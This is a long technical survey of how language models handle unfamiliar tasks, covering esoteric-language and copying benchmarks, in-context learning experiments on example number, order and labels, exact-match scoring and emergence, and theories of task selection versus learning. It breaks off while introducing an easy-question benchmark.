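*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on the same 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and several unfamiliar "esoteric" languages, which people mostly invent as jokes or puzzles. In Shakespeare, for example, a program is a play script whose dialogue carries out the computation. The best of five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, with or without examples in the prompt. The highest score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, or about nine problems, in Befunge-98.

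The problems were the same, so the language must have caused the drop. The comparison is less clean than the one between two cipher shifts, because esoteric languages are awkward by design as well as rare. The scores may also be a poor guide to how a model with better tools would perform. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) uses problems from the same benchmark and reports that coding agents adapt by writing programs that produce other programs.

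Failure at exact copying seems to have a different cause. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked models to repeat strings made up of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists without altering the numbers. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on a substantial share of the strings. Accuracy often fell well below 50% as the strings got longer, even though the strings were far shorter than the models' input limits.

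Wen and colleagues found that predictable text can be harder for models to copy. They built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a short block, then flipped some of the symbols at random. The fewer symbols they flipped, the less accurately all three models copied the string. Their explanation is that a model finds its place by matching what it has just written to an earlier passage, and a repetitive string contains many matching passages.

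The researchers trace this to positional encoding, the way a transformer represents where each token is in the text. They trained small models with a version that arranges text in rows and columns, so that each symbol of the copy lines up with the original. A one-layer model of this kind perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times as long as those it was trained on. Qwen3-8B, an existing model with standard positional encoding, still made copying errors after they fine-tuned it on the task.

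## Experiments that vary the number, order and wording of examples

A low score may mean that a model cannot do a task, or only that the prompt suited it badly. Researchers can check by repeating the task with more examples, the same examples in a different order, or different instructions. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports tests of this kind covering about 1.89 million predictions.

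### Nine tasks with exact rules

De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE, all of which are now out of date. Each prompt had between 0 and 100 examples. The plainest prompts contained only the examples. Others added a description of the rule, the code behind the test items, or worked steps for every example. One style used instructions that a program had revised to raise the score.

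Programs generated the test items from exact rules, so the models had probably not seen the answers in training. Eight of the nine tasks have yes-or-no answers. De Wynter flipped 5% of the labels, so a model that had learned a rule perfectly would score about 95%.

The table shows the best score for each task, averaged over the models. The last column estimates how many questions the models could solve, assuming they guessed on the rest. With 5% of the labels flipped, a model that solves a share s of a yes-or-no task has an expected score of 0.50 + 0.45s.

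| Task | Best average | Estimated share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Find the pattern "abcabb" in a string | 94% | 98% |
| Check that a path visits every point of a network once | 89% | 87% |
| Check a vending machine's final balance | 81% | 69% |
| Decide whether a string has an even number of zeros | 80% | 67% |
| Check the moves that fill a gap in a maze path | 77% | 60% |
| Check the result of adding and removing items on a stack | 73% | 51% |
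| Check the moves through a whole maze | 63% | 29% |
| Check whether one string is another in reverse | 61% | 24% |
| Calculate a vending machine's balance | 16% | 16% |

The models' raw scores are far higher for checking a reversal than for calculating a balance, but the gap is much smaller after the correction. Guessing would not score 50% on the balance task, though a guess may occasionally be right, because the balance in the paper's sample prompt is always a multiple of five from 0 to 25.

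The reversal task is also easier than the one GPT-3 failed, since the model only has to judge a finished reversal. The strings consist of units such as "gfx" and "ltintprk", and reversing a string changes the order of the units but not the letters within them. GPT-4o reached 77% with its best prompt and GPT-4 Turbo 71%, while the other two models stayed near chance at 54% and 55%. A nearest-neighbor classifier, a simple program that labels a new string by its similarity to stored ones, scored 72%, though such programs need a lot of training data.

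De Wynter also compared tasks that need the same kind of computation. Finding a pattern and checking the moves through a maze can both be done by a machine that reads its input once with a fixed amount of memory, but the models' best averages on these tasks were 31 points apart. Checking a reversal and checking a stack both require memory that grows with the input, and their best averages were 12 points apart. This is good evidence that formal similarity does not predict a model's score. It is weaker evidence that equally hard tasks get unequal scores, because the mazes averaged 429 characters and the pattern strings 40.

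### Unreadable answers and longer strings

Some scores are far below chance. When the prompt contained two examples and nothing else, the models averaged 9% on filling the gap in a maze path. With 100 examples, the same style of prompt gave 77%, the best result for that task. Most answers to the two-example prompts were probably in a form that the scoring program could not read. De Wynter counted such answers as wrong and, in most prompt styles, cut the model off after three tokens.

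Leaving out unreadable answers raised the average from 43% to 53% for examples-only prompts and from 46% to 56% for prompts with worked steps. Part of what the models learned from extra examples was therefore how to write a readable answer, as in Pushkin and colleagues' test with the four hash signs. Seven of the nine best averages came from prompts with 50 or 100 examples, so a test with only a handful of examples would have underestimated these models.

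De Wynter then made the test strings less and less like the examples, mostly by making them longer. In pattern matching, the average length rose from 40 characters to 179, and in reversal from 86 to 567. Accuracy fell with all five main prompt styles, and it fell about three times as fast with worked steps as with a plain description. De Wynter concludes that the models rely too much on accidental regularities in the examples.

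A 1,024-token limit on answers with worked steps may explain some of this fall. In the pattern-matching examples, the working takes roughly 20 tokens per character, so a model that copied this format would reach the limit after about 50 characters. The models' lowest average for pattern matching, 24%, also came from a prompt with worked steps, although they scored 94% on the same task when the prompt had 50 examples and the code.

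De Wynter left reasoning models out of the main comparison and expected them to do much better, so these results are poor evidence about current systems.

### Rules that only the examples convey

De Wynter tested how much the instructions matter by replacing them with nonsense, such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus", and leaving the examples intact. With few examples, scores were low and sometimes zero. With 50 or 100 examples, scores reached 80% on counting zeros, the same as with the best ordinary prompt, and 92% on pattern matching, two points below the best ordinary prompt. The models had evidently learned something about these tasks from the examples alone.

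De Wynter's conclusion that wording matters little once there are enough examples fits only about half of the tasks. With nonsense instructions instead of ordinary prompts, the best average fell from 61% to 51% for reversal, from 63% to 54% for the whole maze and from 73% to 56% for the stack. The lower scores are all close to chance. Nonsense in the worked steps did much more harm. The average score was only 23%, largely because so many answers were unreadable.

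*ICLEval* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested tasks closer to text editing. In one, the examples put four words in the order fourth, third, first, second, and the model has to reorder a new list the same way. Other tasks involve removing duplicates or converting a table from one format to another. The prompts need little outside knowledge, and the researchers scored nearly all answers by exact match. The table gives results for three of Meta's models.

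| Task group | LLaMA-7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of items | 54% | 94% | 94% |
| Text formats | 68% | 69% | 90% |
| Duplicates, counts and relations | 27% | 61% | 87% |
| Operations on lists of numbers | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| Completing a string from earlier in the text | 87% | 57% | 64% |

Some of the groups include classification questions, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the changes between models are still uneven. Llama 3 8B is about the same size as LLaMA-7B but did 40 points better on order, only one point better on formats and 30 points worse on completing a string. Even TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, scored 89% on string completion. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to tokenizers. The prompt stops halfway through a string of random letters and digits, presumably at a point where some tokenizers would not normally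 split it.

Chen and colleagues also tested Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese open-weight model, at several points during its pretraining. Its scores on these tasks hardly rose after the first 220 billion tokens, while its TriviaQA score kept rising through the rest of the 2.6 trillion. A model can therefore get better at trivia while barely improving at following examples, which is a reason not to infer one ability from the other.

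### Examples with the wrong answers

If a model learns a task from its examples, wrong answers in them should mislead it. Here is a prompt in which both are wrong:

```
Review: Dull from start to finish. Sentiment: positive
Review: I wanted to watch it again. Sentiment: negative
Review: A lovely film. Sentiment:
```

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six early models, including GPT-3, prompts containing 16 examples with randomly chosen labels. The 26 datasets covered tasks such as judging sentiment, spotting paraphrases and answering multiple-choice questions. Random labels usually lowered scores by no more than five points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

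Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. When the examples had only texts or only labels, scores were close to those without any examples, or worse. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out. Min and colleagues suggest that the models had learned in pretraining to associate favorable reviews with the word "positive".

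Some results differ from these averages. On financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also cite later work in which reversing every label, so that the examples were consistently wrong, lowered scores substantially.

The finding probably applies less to text editing. A model that can already classify sentiment can do so despite wrong labels, but it has to infer an arbitrary rule from the examples alone. Min and colleagues warn that artificial tasks may depend more on correct labels, and they did not test tasks in which the model writes free text. Their result offers one explanation for why 100 examples helped GPT-3 no more than one example did on the reversed-words task. If examples mostly direct a model to something it can already do, adding more will not supply a missing skill.

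### Order and bias toward certain answers

The order of examples had a large effect on early models, even though it contains no information about most tasks. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 (2.7 billion weights) four film reviews labeled as positive or negative. Changing only their order raised the model's accuracy on new reviews from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%.

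Zhao and colleagues traced much of this variation to three biases. The model favored answers that were frequent in the examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in general text. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, it labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On factual questions, half of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the examples, although one of those four was correct for only a quarter of the questions.

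The researchers measured the bias by replacing the new review with "N/A", which has no sentiment. In one prompt, the model still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability for "N/A" corrects for this. Suppose that for a real review the model gives 60% to "Positive" and 40% to "Negative":

```
Positive: 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97
Negative: 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05
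```

The corrected answer is "Negative". This method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points without any new examples or training. Many of the errors had therefore come from the bias rather than from an inability to judge the text.

No order of examples is best for every model. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on a larger version of GPT-2 and 51.6% on a smaller one. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. On film reviews, the typical spread between prompts was 10.7 points for the small GPT-3 and 0.6 for the full one. The full model still had a spread of 7.3 points when sorting sentences into subjective and objective.

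Newer models' scores vary much less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models, including OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano, with ten orders of each of ten sets of examples. Changing the order produced an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for changing the examples themselves. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. An order that worked well on one set of math problems did no better than an average order on another.

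De Wynter disagrees that order matters much, because shuffling the examples hardly changed average accuracy. Li and colleagues used 8 to 28 examples and measured the spread between orders, while de Wynter used up to 100 and mainly compared averages over many tasks and prompts, in which gains and losses can cancel out. GPT-4o's best score on the stack task with worked steps was 71% in the original order and 92% after shuffling, so order could still matter a lot in a particular prompt.

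De Wynter also gave GPT-4o examples that all had the same answer. The model averaged 63% when the prompt described the rule, about the same as with mixed answers. Without a description it averaged 48%, roughly what a model would get by repeating that answer every time. A written instruction may therefore protect a model from the bias toward frequent answers that Zhao and colleagues found.

### Hundreds of examples, and training on them instead

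Newer models can take much longer prompts than GPT-3 could, and in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) used hundreds or thousands of examples. The larger number of examples significantly improved performance on a wide range of tasks and, unlike a few examples, could override biases from pretraining. They also found that prompts with problems but no solutions could be quite effective on complex reasoning tasks. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that part of the benefit comes from showing the model what the inputs look like.

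More examples do not help every model equally. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports tests on ten sets of images. On nine of them, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled. GPT-4o also improved on most sets, but much less steadily. A model that does badly with five examples may therefore do well with 500, though on this pattern each equal gain takes more additional examples than the last.

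Another check is to fine-tune the model on the examples instead of putting them in the prompt. If this raises the score, the examples contained enough information for a higher score, and the model failed to use it when prompted. *TART* (Bhatia, Narayan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on yes-or-no classification tasks, using the same examples. Prompting scored up to 30 points lower than fine-tuning.

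Bhatia and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier on the numbers the unmodified model computes for each text. Suppose prompting scores 60%, the classifier 84% and fine-tuning 90%. The model's internal numbers then contain enough information to score 84%, so 24 of the 30 points separating prompting from fine-tuning come from the prompted model's failure to use that information. In the actual experiments, this failure accounted for up to 79% of the gap.

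The researchers then attached a small network trained only on artificial number problems, with no language. It brought the models to within 3.1% of fine-tuning on average, which supports the claim that the information was already in the models. The models were old and had at most 6 billion weights, and the tasks involved sorting texts, so the result may not apply to reversing a word. Agarwal and colleagues found that prompts with many examples performed about as well as fine-tuning.

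Fine-tuning can also make a model's performance more uneven. After Bhatia and colleagues trained a small model to classify news, its accuracy on the other tasks fell by about 26% on average.

### How exact match can turn steady gains into a sudden rise

Exact-match scoring can hide partial skill even when the prompt is good, as the earlier figures for reversing six- and ten-letter words showed. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this effect to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. If a model gets each character right independently with probability p, it gets all L characters of an answer right with probability p^L, while the expected number of wrong characters is L(1 − p). The table applies these formulas to a seven-letter word and a 40-character sentence.

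| Accuracy per character | Wrong letters in the word | Word exactly right | Sentence exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 0.8% | almost 0% |
| 60% | 2.8 | 2.8% | almost 0% |
| 70% | 2.1 | 8.2% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 21.0% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.7 | 47.8% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 0.07 | 93.2% | 66.9% |

The number of wrong letters falls steadily, but the exact-match score for the sentence stays near zero and then jumps from 1.5% to 66.9% in the last step. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model in the first row has almost a 50% chance of getting none of 100 words right, which would look like a complete lack of skill.

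Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden improvements depend on how answers are scored. They gave GPT-3 models of different sizes two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, with two examples in the prompt. When answers were scored by exact match, performance improved suddenly at the largest size. When the same answers were scored by edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance by exact match. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labeled as sudden appeared under exact match or multiple-choice scoring.

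Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists think the work by Schaeffer and colleagues does not fully dispel the idea of sudden gains. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that the jumps disappear under other measures, and argues that Schaeffer and colleagues set a very strict threshold for counting a BIG-bench result as sudden. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of accuracy scores, but still finds abrupt changes when it measures small models in other ways. The argument about scoring is mathematically sound, but it shows only that a jump in exact match is not enough to establish a sudden change in the model. It does not rule one out.

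The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much exact match affected GPT-3's scores on word puzzles. If every word had seven letters and the errors were independent, a score of 0.44% on reversed words would mean that the model got about 46% of letters right, and the 67.2% for words with inserted characters would mean about 94%. A 150-fold difference in exact-match scores would then correspond to only a twofold difference in letter accuracy. GPT-3's errors were surely not independent, so these figures are only an illustration, but they suggest that exact match exaggerated a gap that already existed.

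Exact match is still the right measure for someone who needs a finished text, because they would have to correct a sentence with four wrong characters before using it.

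## Theory of how examples pick out or teach a task

Wrong labels in the examples did little harm in Min and colleagues' tests, which suggests that examples mainly tell a model which familiar task to do. But in de Wynter's tests, models followed some exact rules from examples alone, which looks more like learning. On the selection account, examples identify a task that the model already learned in pretraining. On the learning account, the model runs a general procedure that fits a new rule to the examples. The accounts differ most on tasks that never occurred in pretraining, which only a learning procedure could handle.

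### Selecting a task from pretraining

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, begin with the fact that most documents keep to one subject and format. Short biographies usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model can predict the text better once it has inferred that the text is a biography. A few-shot prompt that lists people with their nationalities doesn't look like a real document, because biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another's name. But the same inference still works, so the model can tell that a nationality should come next.

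In mathematical terms, the model applies Bayes' rule to tasks:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(example 1 | task) × P(example 2 | task) × …

P(task) is the prior, which reflects how common the task was in pretraining. Suppose a prompt could fit a common task or a rare one, the prior odds of the rare task are 1 to 1,000, and each example is ten times as likely under the rare task as under the common one.

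| Examples | Odds of the rare task | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

A rare task therefore takes only a few more examples to recognize than a common one. If the task were another 1,000 times rarer, three more examples would make up for it. But if the prior is exactly zero, no number of examples can help, because zero times anything is zero.

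How much an example helps identify a task depends on which other tasks it fits. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, point out that "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city". A hundred such examples would leave the odds between those two tasks unchanged, whereas "Australia → Sydney" rules out capitals. They also asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, one with eight times as many weights as the other, to name the sport associated with a country. With eight ambiguous examples, the smaller model scored 16% and the larger one 20%. Using eight examples of distinctive national sports instead raised both scores by 40 points, to 56% and 60%, far more than the four-point gain from using the larger model.

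Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the model makes the best possible prediction, provided that the clues within each example outweigh the confusion caused by the unnatural jumps between examples. They tested the theory on artificial documents generated from five "concepts", each a set of rules about which symbols tend to follow which. Small transformers trained on these documents became more accurate as the number and length of the examples in the prompt increased. When the prompts came from five new concepts, the examples didn't help.

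### Recognizing a task without being able to do it

Bayes' rule identifies only the task that the prompt probably calls for. If a model picks the right task with probability r and then carries it out correctly with probability c, its expected score is about r × c. Five examples raise r to 99% in the table above, but if c is 0.5%, the model still scores about 0.5%. Xie and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this problem because it assumes the model has learned the pretraining text perfectly.

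A few examples can be strong evidence that the task is to reverse words rather than shuffle their letters. The seven letters of "objects" have 5,040 possible orders, so a random shuffle would produce "stcejbo" once in 5,040 tries on average, while reversal always produces it. Each example with seven different letters therefore multiplies the odds of reversal over shuffling by 5,040. Even if the prior odds of reversal were one to a million, two examples would raise them to about 25 to 1.

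Yet GPT-3 did no better at reversing words with a hundred examples than with one. The scores can't distinguish between three possible explanations. GPT-3 may have recognized the task but been unable to carry it out. It may have been unable to identify the order of the letters in its tokens, so the examples gave it little evidence of what the task was. Or its prior for the task may have been practically zero.

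### Running a learning procedure on the examples

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a small transformer on number problems instead of text. In each prompt, a hidden rule multiplies every number in a list by its own multiplier and adds up the results. Here is a version with two numbers:

```
(1, 0) → 2
(0, 1) → 3
(4, 5) → ?
```

The multipliers are 2 and 3, so the answer is 4 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 23. The real lists had 20 numbers, so it takes 20 examples to determine the rule. With 20 or more examples, least squares, the standard method for such problems, has no error. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Always answering zero would give an error of about 1.

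Memorization can't explain this result. The model was trained on 32 million rules, but using the closest of them would have given an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a model on only 10,000 rules, and it did about as well as the original, even though using the closest of those rules would have given an error of 0.5. Both models must have been calculating their answers from the examples.

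Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, asked what the calculation might be. They proved that a transformer's layers can carry out gradient descent, which starts with a guess at the multipliers and adjusts it to reduce the error on each example. Each adjustment takes a fixed number of layers, so making more adjustments requires a deeper network. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. But when they trained transformers on problems without noise, the predictions closely matched those of least squares, and matched those of other standard methods much less well.

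In both accounts, the model may be applying Bayes' rule. The priors would differ, since one model selects from a short list of known rules and the other can fit any rule. If the prior allows every combination of multipliers, Bayes' rule leads to a standard fitting method.

A learning procedure can also work on letters. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a transformer trained to decode ciphers that replace each letter of the alphabet with another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so the same key never came up twice. The model became more accurate as the prompt included more pairs of coded and plain characters, and it could often decode a character that had not yet appeared. Unlike a language model, however, it received each character separately and was trained only on this task.

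### Recognition and learning in language models

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, looked for both processes in real language models. In what they call "task recognition", the model identifies the task from the inputs and possible labels, then relies on what it already knows. In "task learning", the model picks up a new mapping from how the examples pair inputs with labels. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, an older Meta model family, on 16 classification datasets.

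| Labels in the examples | What the model can use | Effect of larger models and more examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Recognition and learning | Highest scores overall |
| Random | Recognition only | Scores stay roughly flat |
| Arbitrary numbers or letters, used consistently | Learning only | Scores rise steeply |

Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, beat chance by about 10 points with eight randomly labeled examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. Min and colleagues' finding that labels hardly matter therefore holds best for small models.

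Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, argue that it is. If the examples label positive film reviews 7 and negative ones 3, a model can judge the sentiment of a new review as it already knows how to, find an earlier review with the same sentiment and copy its number. The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with these two steps. After training on many different labels, the models could handle labels they had never seen. When the rule for sorting the inputs was new, training on more labels made no difference.

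The same researchers gave Llama 3 8B up to about 1,000 examples of words that a random mathematical rule had sorted into ten groups. The model scored close to 10%, which is chance. It did far better when the same word had appeared earlier and it could copy the label. This suggests that the models in Pan and colleagues' tests learned the arbitrary labels as new names for distinctions they could already make.

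Some evidence suggests that task recognition and task learning are separate inside a model. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, traced them to different attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The recognition heads move the model's internal state toward the range of answers the task allows, and the learning heads move it toward the correct answer within that range. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition correlates with worse in-context learning.

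### From selection to learning as tasks become more varied

Researchers can control exactly which rules a small transformer is trained on, though they can't list the tasks in a collection of web text. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew every training prompt from a fixed list of rules, using number problems like Garg and colleagues', with eight multipliers. They then compared the model with two ideal predictors, one limited to the rules on the list and one that allows for every possible rule.

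When the list had up to about 64 rules, the model behaved like the list-only predictor, doing well on rules from the list and badly on new ones. As the list grew, the model moved toward the general predictor. The effect of more training on the same list changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below that threshold, it made the model behave more like the list-only predictor, while above it, the model got better at rules that were not on the list.

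The list-only predictor is by definition the best possible at the training task, so the model handled new rules only because it did not fit its training data perfectly. Larger models needed more rules before they generalized, while a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number needed.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how much the training rules differed. They treated each rule as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained models only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. Models trained with a limit of up to about 120° did well only within that limit, while those trained with a wider limit did equally well in every direction, including directions nearly opposite the fixed one.

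That result is less dramatic than it sounds, since in ten dimensions a range of 120° contains about 94% of all directions. But the missing 6% were the rules least like the training ones, and an ideal Bayesian predictor that gave them a prior of zero could not have learned them from any number of examples. The transformers evidently did not have this absolute limit, since they did better than that predictor even when the range was only 45°, which covers under 1% of directions, although their errors outside it were still large.

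*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer. The error depends on how well the pretraining rules match the test rules. When the match is poor, pretraining on a greater variety of rules can increase the error. The same measure of match predicted the performance of ordinary small transformers.

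Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, describe a related trade-off. If extreme, unusual tasks make up a larger share of pretraining, the model becomes better at selecting the right task when the test differs from the training data, but worse at generalizing to new tasks when training data are limited. Adding some odd tasks to pretraining may therefore help a model recognize a task but make it worse at performing it.

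### Reaching a new task through familiar steps

Tong and colleagues suggest a way around a zero prior. A model that can never select a task as a whole may still complete it as a chain of tasks it knows. For example, it could reverse a word by spelling it out, reversing the separate letters and joining them again. A chain of three steps that each fail 1% of the time fails at most about 3% of the time, but a single unreliable step can make the whole chain unreliable.

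The researchers tested this with Llama 3.2 3B, which they had fine-tuned to add six-digit numbers. They asked it for seven-digit sums and gave it one of two plans. The first used six-digit addition, one-digit addition and multiplication by ten, while the second included seven-digit additions as intermediate steps. With the second plan, the model did worse than when it answered directly. The comparison was uneven, because the model had 10,000 extra training examples for each operation in the first plan and none for the seven-digit additions. The test also shows only that a model can follow a suitable plan, since the researchers supplied both plans.

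Xie and colleagues raised a similar possibility in 2021. If a model learns general operations such as copying and reordering, it may be able to apply them to content it never saw them used on. Text editing depends heavily on this ability, because a user can ask for a familiar change to any document.

### A network that learned part of a sub-skill

So far, a task has been something that a model either has or lacks. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, shows that a network can acquire a skill unevenly even in a tiny artificial world. In each round of a prediction game, the network receives four records, each of which adds a fraction, such as 1/3, to one of five slots. Only the total in slot 1 matters:

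- A total of 2 or more turns a hidden switch on.
- A total of 1 or less turns it off.
- Any total in between leaves it as it was.

When the switch is off, the next round has a 1/2 chance of a low total in slot 1 and a 1/4 chance each of a middle or high one. When the switch is on, the chances of a low and a high total swap. The network has to predict these chances. Tsiokos never told it to add up the slots, but adding them is the natural sub-skill for making the prediction.

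Training made the totals that the predictions depended on easier to read from the network's internal numbers. After training, a simple classifier could read slot 1's total for 97–98% of new boards, but it could read each of the other totals for only 5–10%, down from 24–37% before training. In another version of the game, where the prediction depended on all five slots, the classifier could read every total 88–95% of the time.

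The skill was uneven even for slot 1. Three networks from a later round of experiments made errors on 58, 328 and 87 of the 24,435 possible boards, and more than 90% of these errors involved totals close to the cutoffs of 1 and 2. The original networks had a tiny average prediction error, but Tsiokos also built sequences in which the network had to retain the switch's position through several middle totals. The worst errors on these sequences were about as large as those produced by predicting with the switch in the wrong position.

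Networks that had learned the sums did not always use them to make predictions. Tsiokos trained some networks to report the sums as well as make predictions, and they misread between 331 and 725 boards. When the reported sums also fed into the prediction, this fell to between 39 and 117. Further training could also destroy the skill. In three runs that started from a network whose sums were perfect, one ordinary training step on prediction alone left only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test sequences correct. A step with a tenth of the learning rate did much less damage.

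These networks had about 40,000 weights, were not transformers and received no solved examples, so the experiment concerns what a network retains from training, not how prompts elicit it. It does suggest why a language model might know spelling unevenly. Predicting ordinary text seldom depends on the fifth letter of a word, so training may do little to keep that letter accessible to the model. Hiraoka and Inui's finding that first letters are easier to recover from embeddings than later ones fits this idea but doesn't confirm it.

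### Predictions for trivia and reversed words

| Task | If examples select a task | If the model learns from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | A few examples identify the task, and the answer comes from stored facts | Examples can't supply a fact they don't contain, so they help little |
| Reversed words | Examples help only if the model met reversal in pretraining and can carry it out | Scores rise with more examples if the procedure covers rules about letters |

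The trivia results don't favor either account, because both predict the small gain that GPT-3 showed. GPT-3's flat scores on reversed words are evidence that it had no general procedure for learning letter rules, but they don't show whether later models have one.

An edit that was absent from a model's training data would be a better test, but it is hard to confirm that an edit was absent. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) treats tasks such as giving a word's first letter as unlikely to appear in pretraining, and reports reasonable accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B with 20 examples. But people often form acronyms from first letters, so the model may have been selecting a task it had learned in pretraining.

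Wang, Wang and colleagues combined recall and reversal in one task. The examples might pair Italy with "emoR" and Japan with "oykoT", making "siraP" the correct answer for France. Llama 3 8B reversed the input ("ecnarF") more often than it gave the correct answer, but did neither very often. The researchers conclude that the model defaulted to the more familiar of two rare tasks. A simpler explanation is that the correct answer takes an extra step, which the model had no room to write out.

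The selection account is also hard to refute in a large model. Its supporters can explain any success by saying the model's prior for the task was above zero, and any failure by saying it was too low, unless someone estimates the task's frequency independently, as McCoy and colleagues did for ciphers. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe which tasks a large model's pretraining covered.

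Small transformers avoid that problem, but most of them train only on prompts in the format of the test, with rules from one mathematical family. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares small transformers with large language models and notes that the large ones also differ in their data and stages of training. We therefore can't infer from a threshold of 16,384 rules or 120° how many editing tasks a language model must train on before it can learn a new one. Small transformers differ most from reasoning models. In theory, a transformer that can write enough intermediate steps can simulate any computation, but the small models in the number problems had to answer without writing any.

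## Repeated easy questions and simulated document work

Testing the leading systems directly avoids the limits of small transformers. But the best models now get nearly every easy question right on a single try, so one score per task no longer reveals much. A group at Google therefore asked easy questions repeatedly to see how often the models answer wrongly. Other groups simulated everyday and office work, in which a model edits long documents or applies information it has just received.

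### One correct answer and sixteen in a row

A model normally picks each token partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose it succeeds with probability p on each try and the tries are independent. Over k tries,

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(success every time) = p^k

Researchers usually call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k. They diverge quickly as the number of tries grows.

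| Correct on a single try | At least once in 4 tries | Every time in 4 tries | Every time in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% | almost 0% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 66% | 19% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 81% | 44% |
| 98% | almost 100% | 92% | 72% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 96% | 85% |
| 99.9% | almost 100% | 99.6% | 98% |

The right measure depends on the job. A programmer who can check each attempt with an automatic test needs only one success, but a company that sends a model's replies to customers unread needs every reply to be right. Over 16 replies, a model that is right 98% of the time has a 28% chance of making at least one mistake, compared with less than 2% for a model that is right 99.9% of the time.

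### Easy questions in families of four

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model must count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them (the answer is four). In another, the model must name the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

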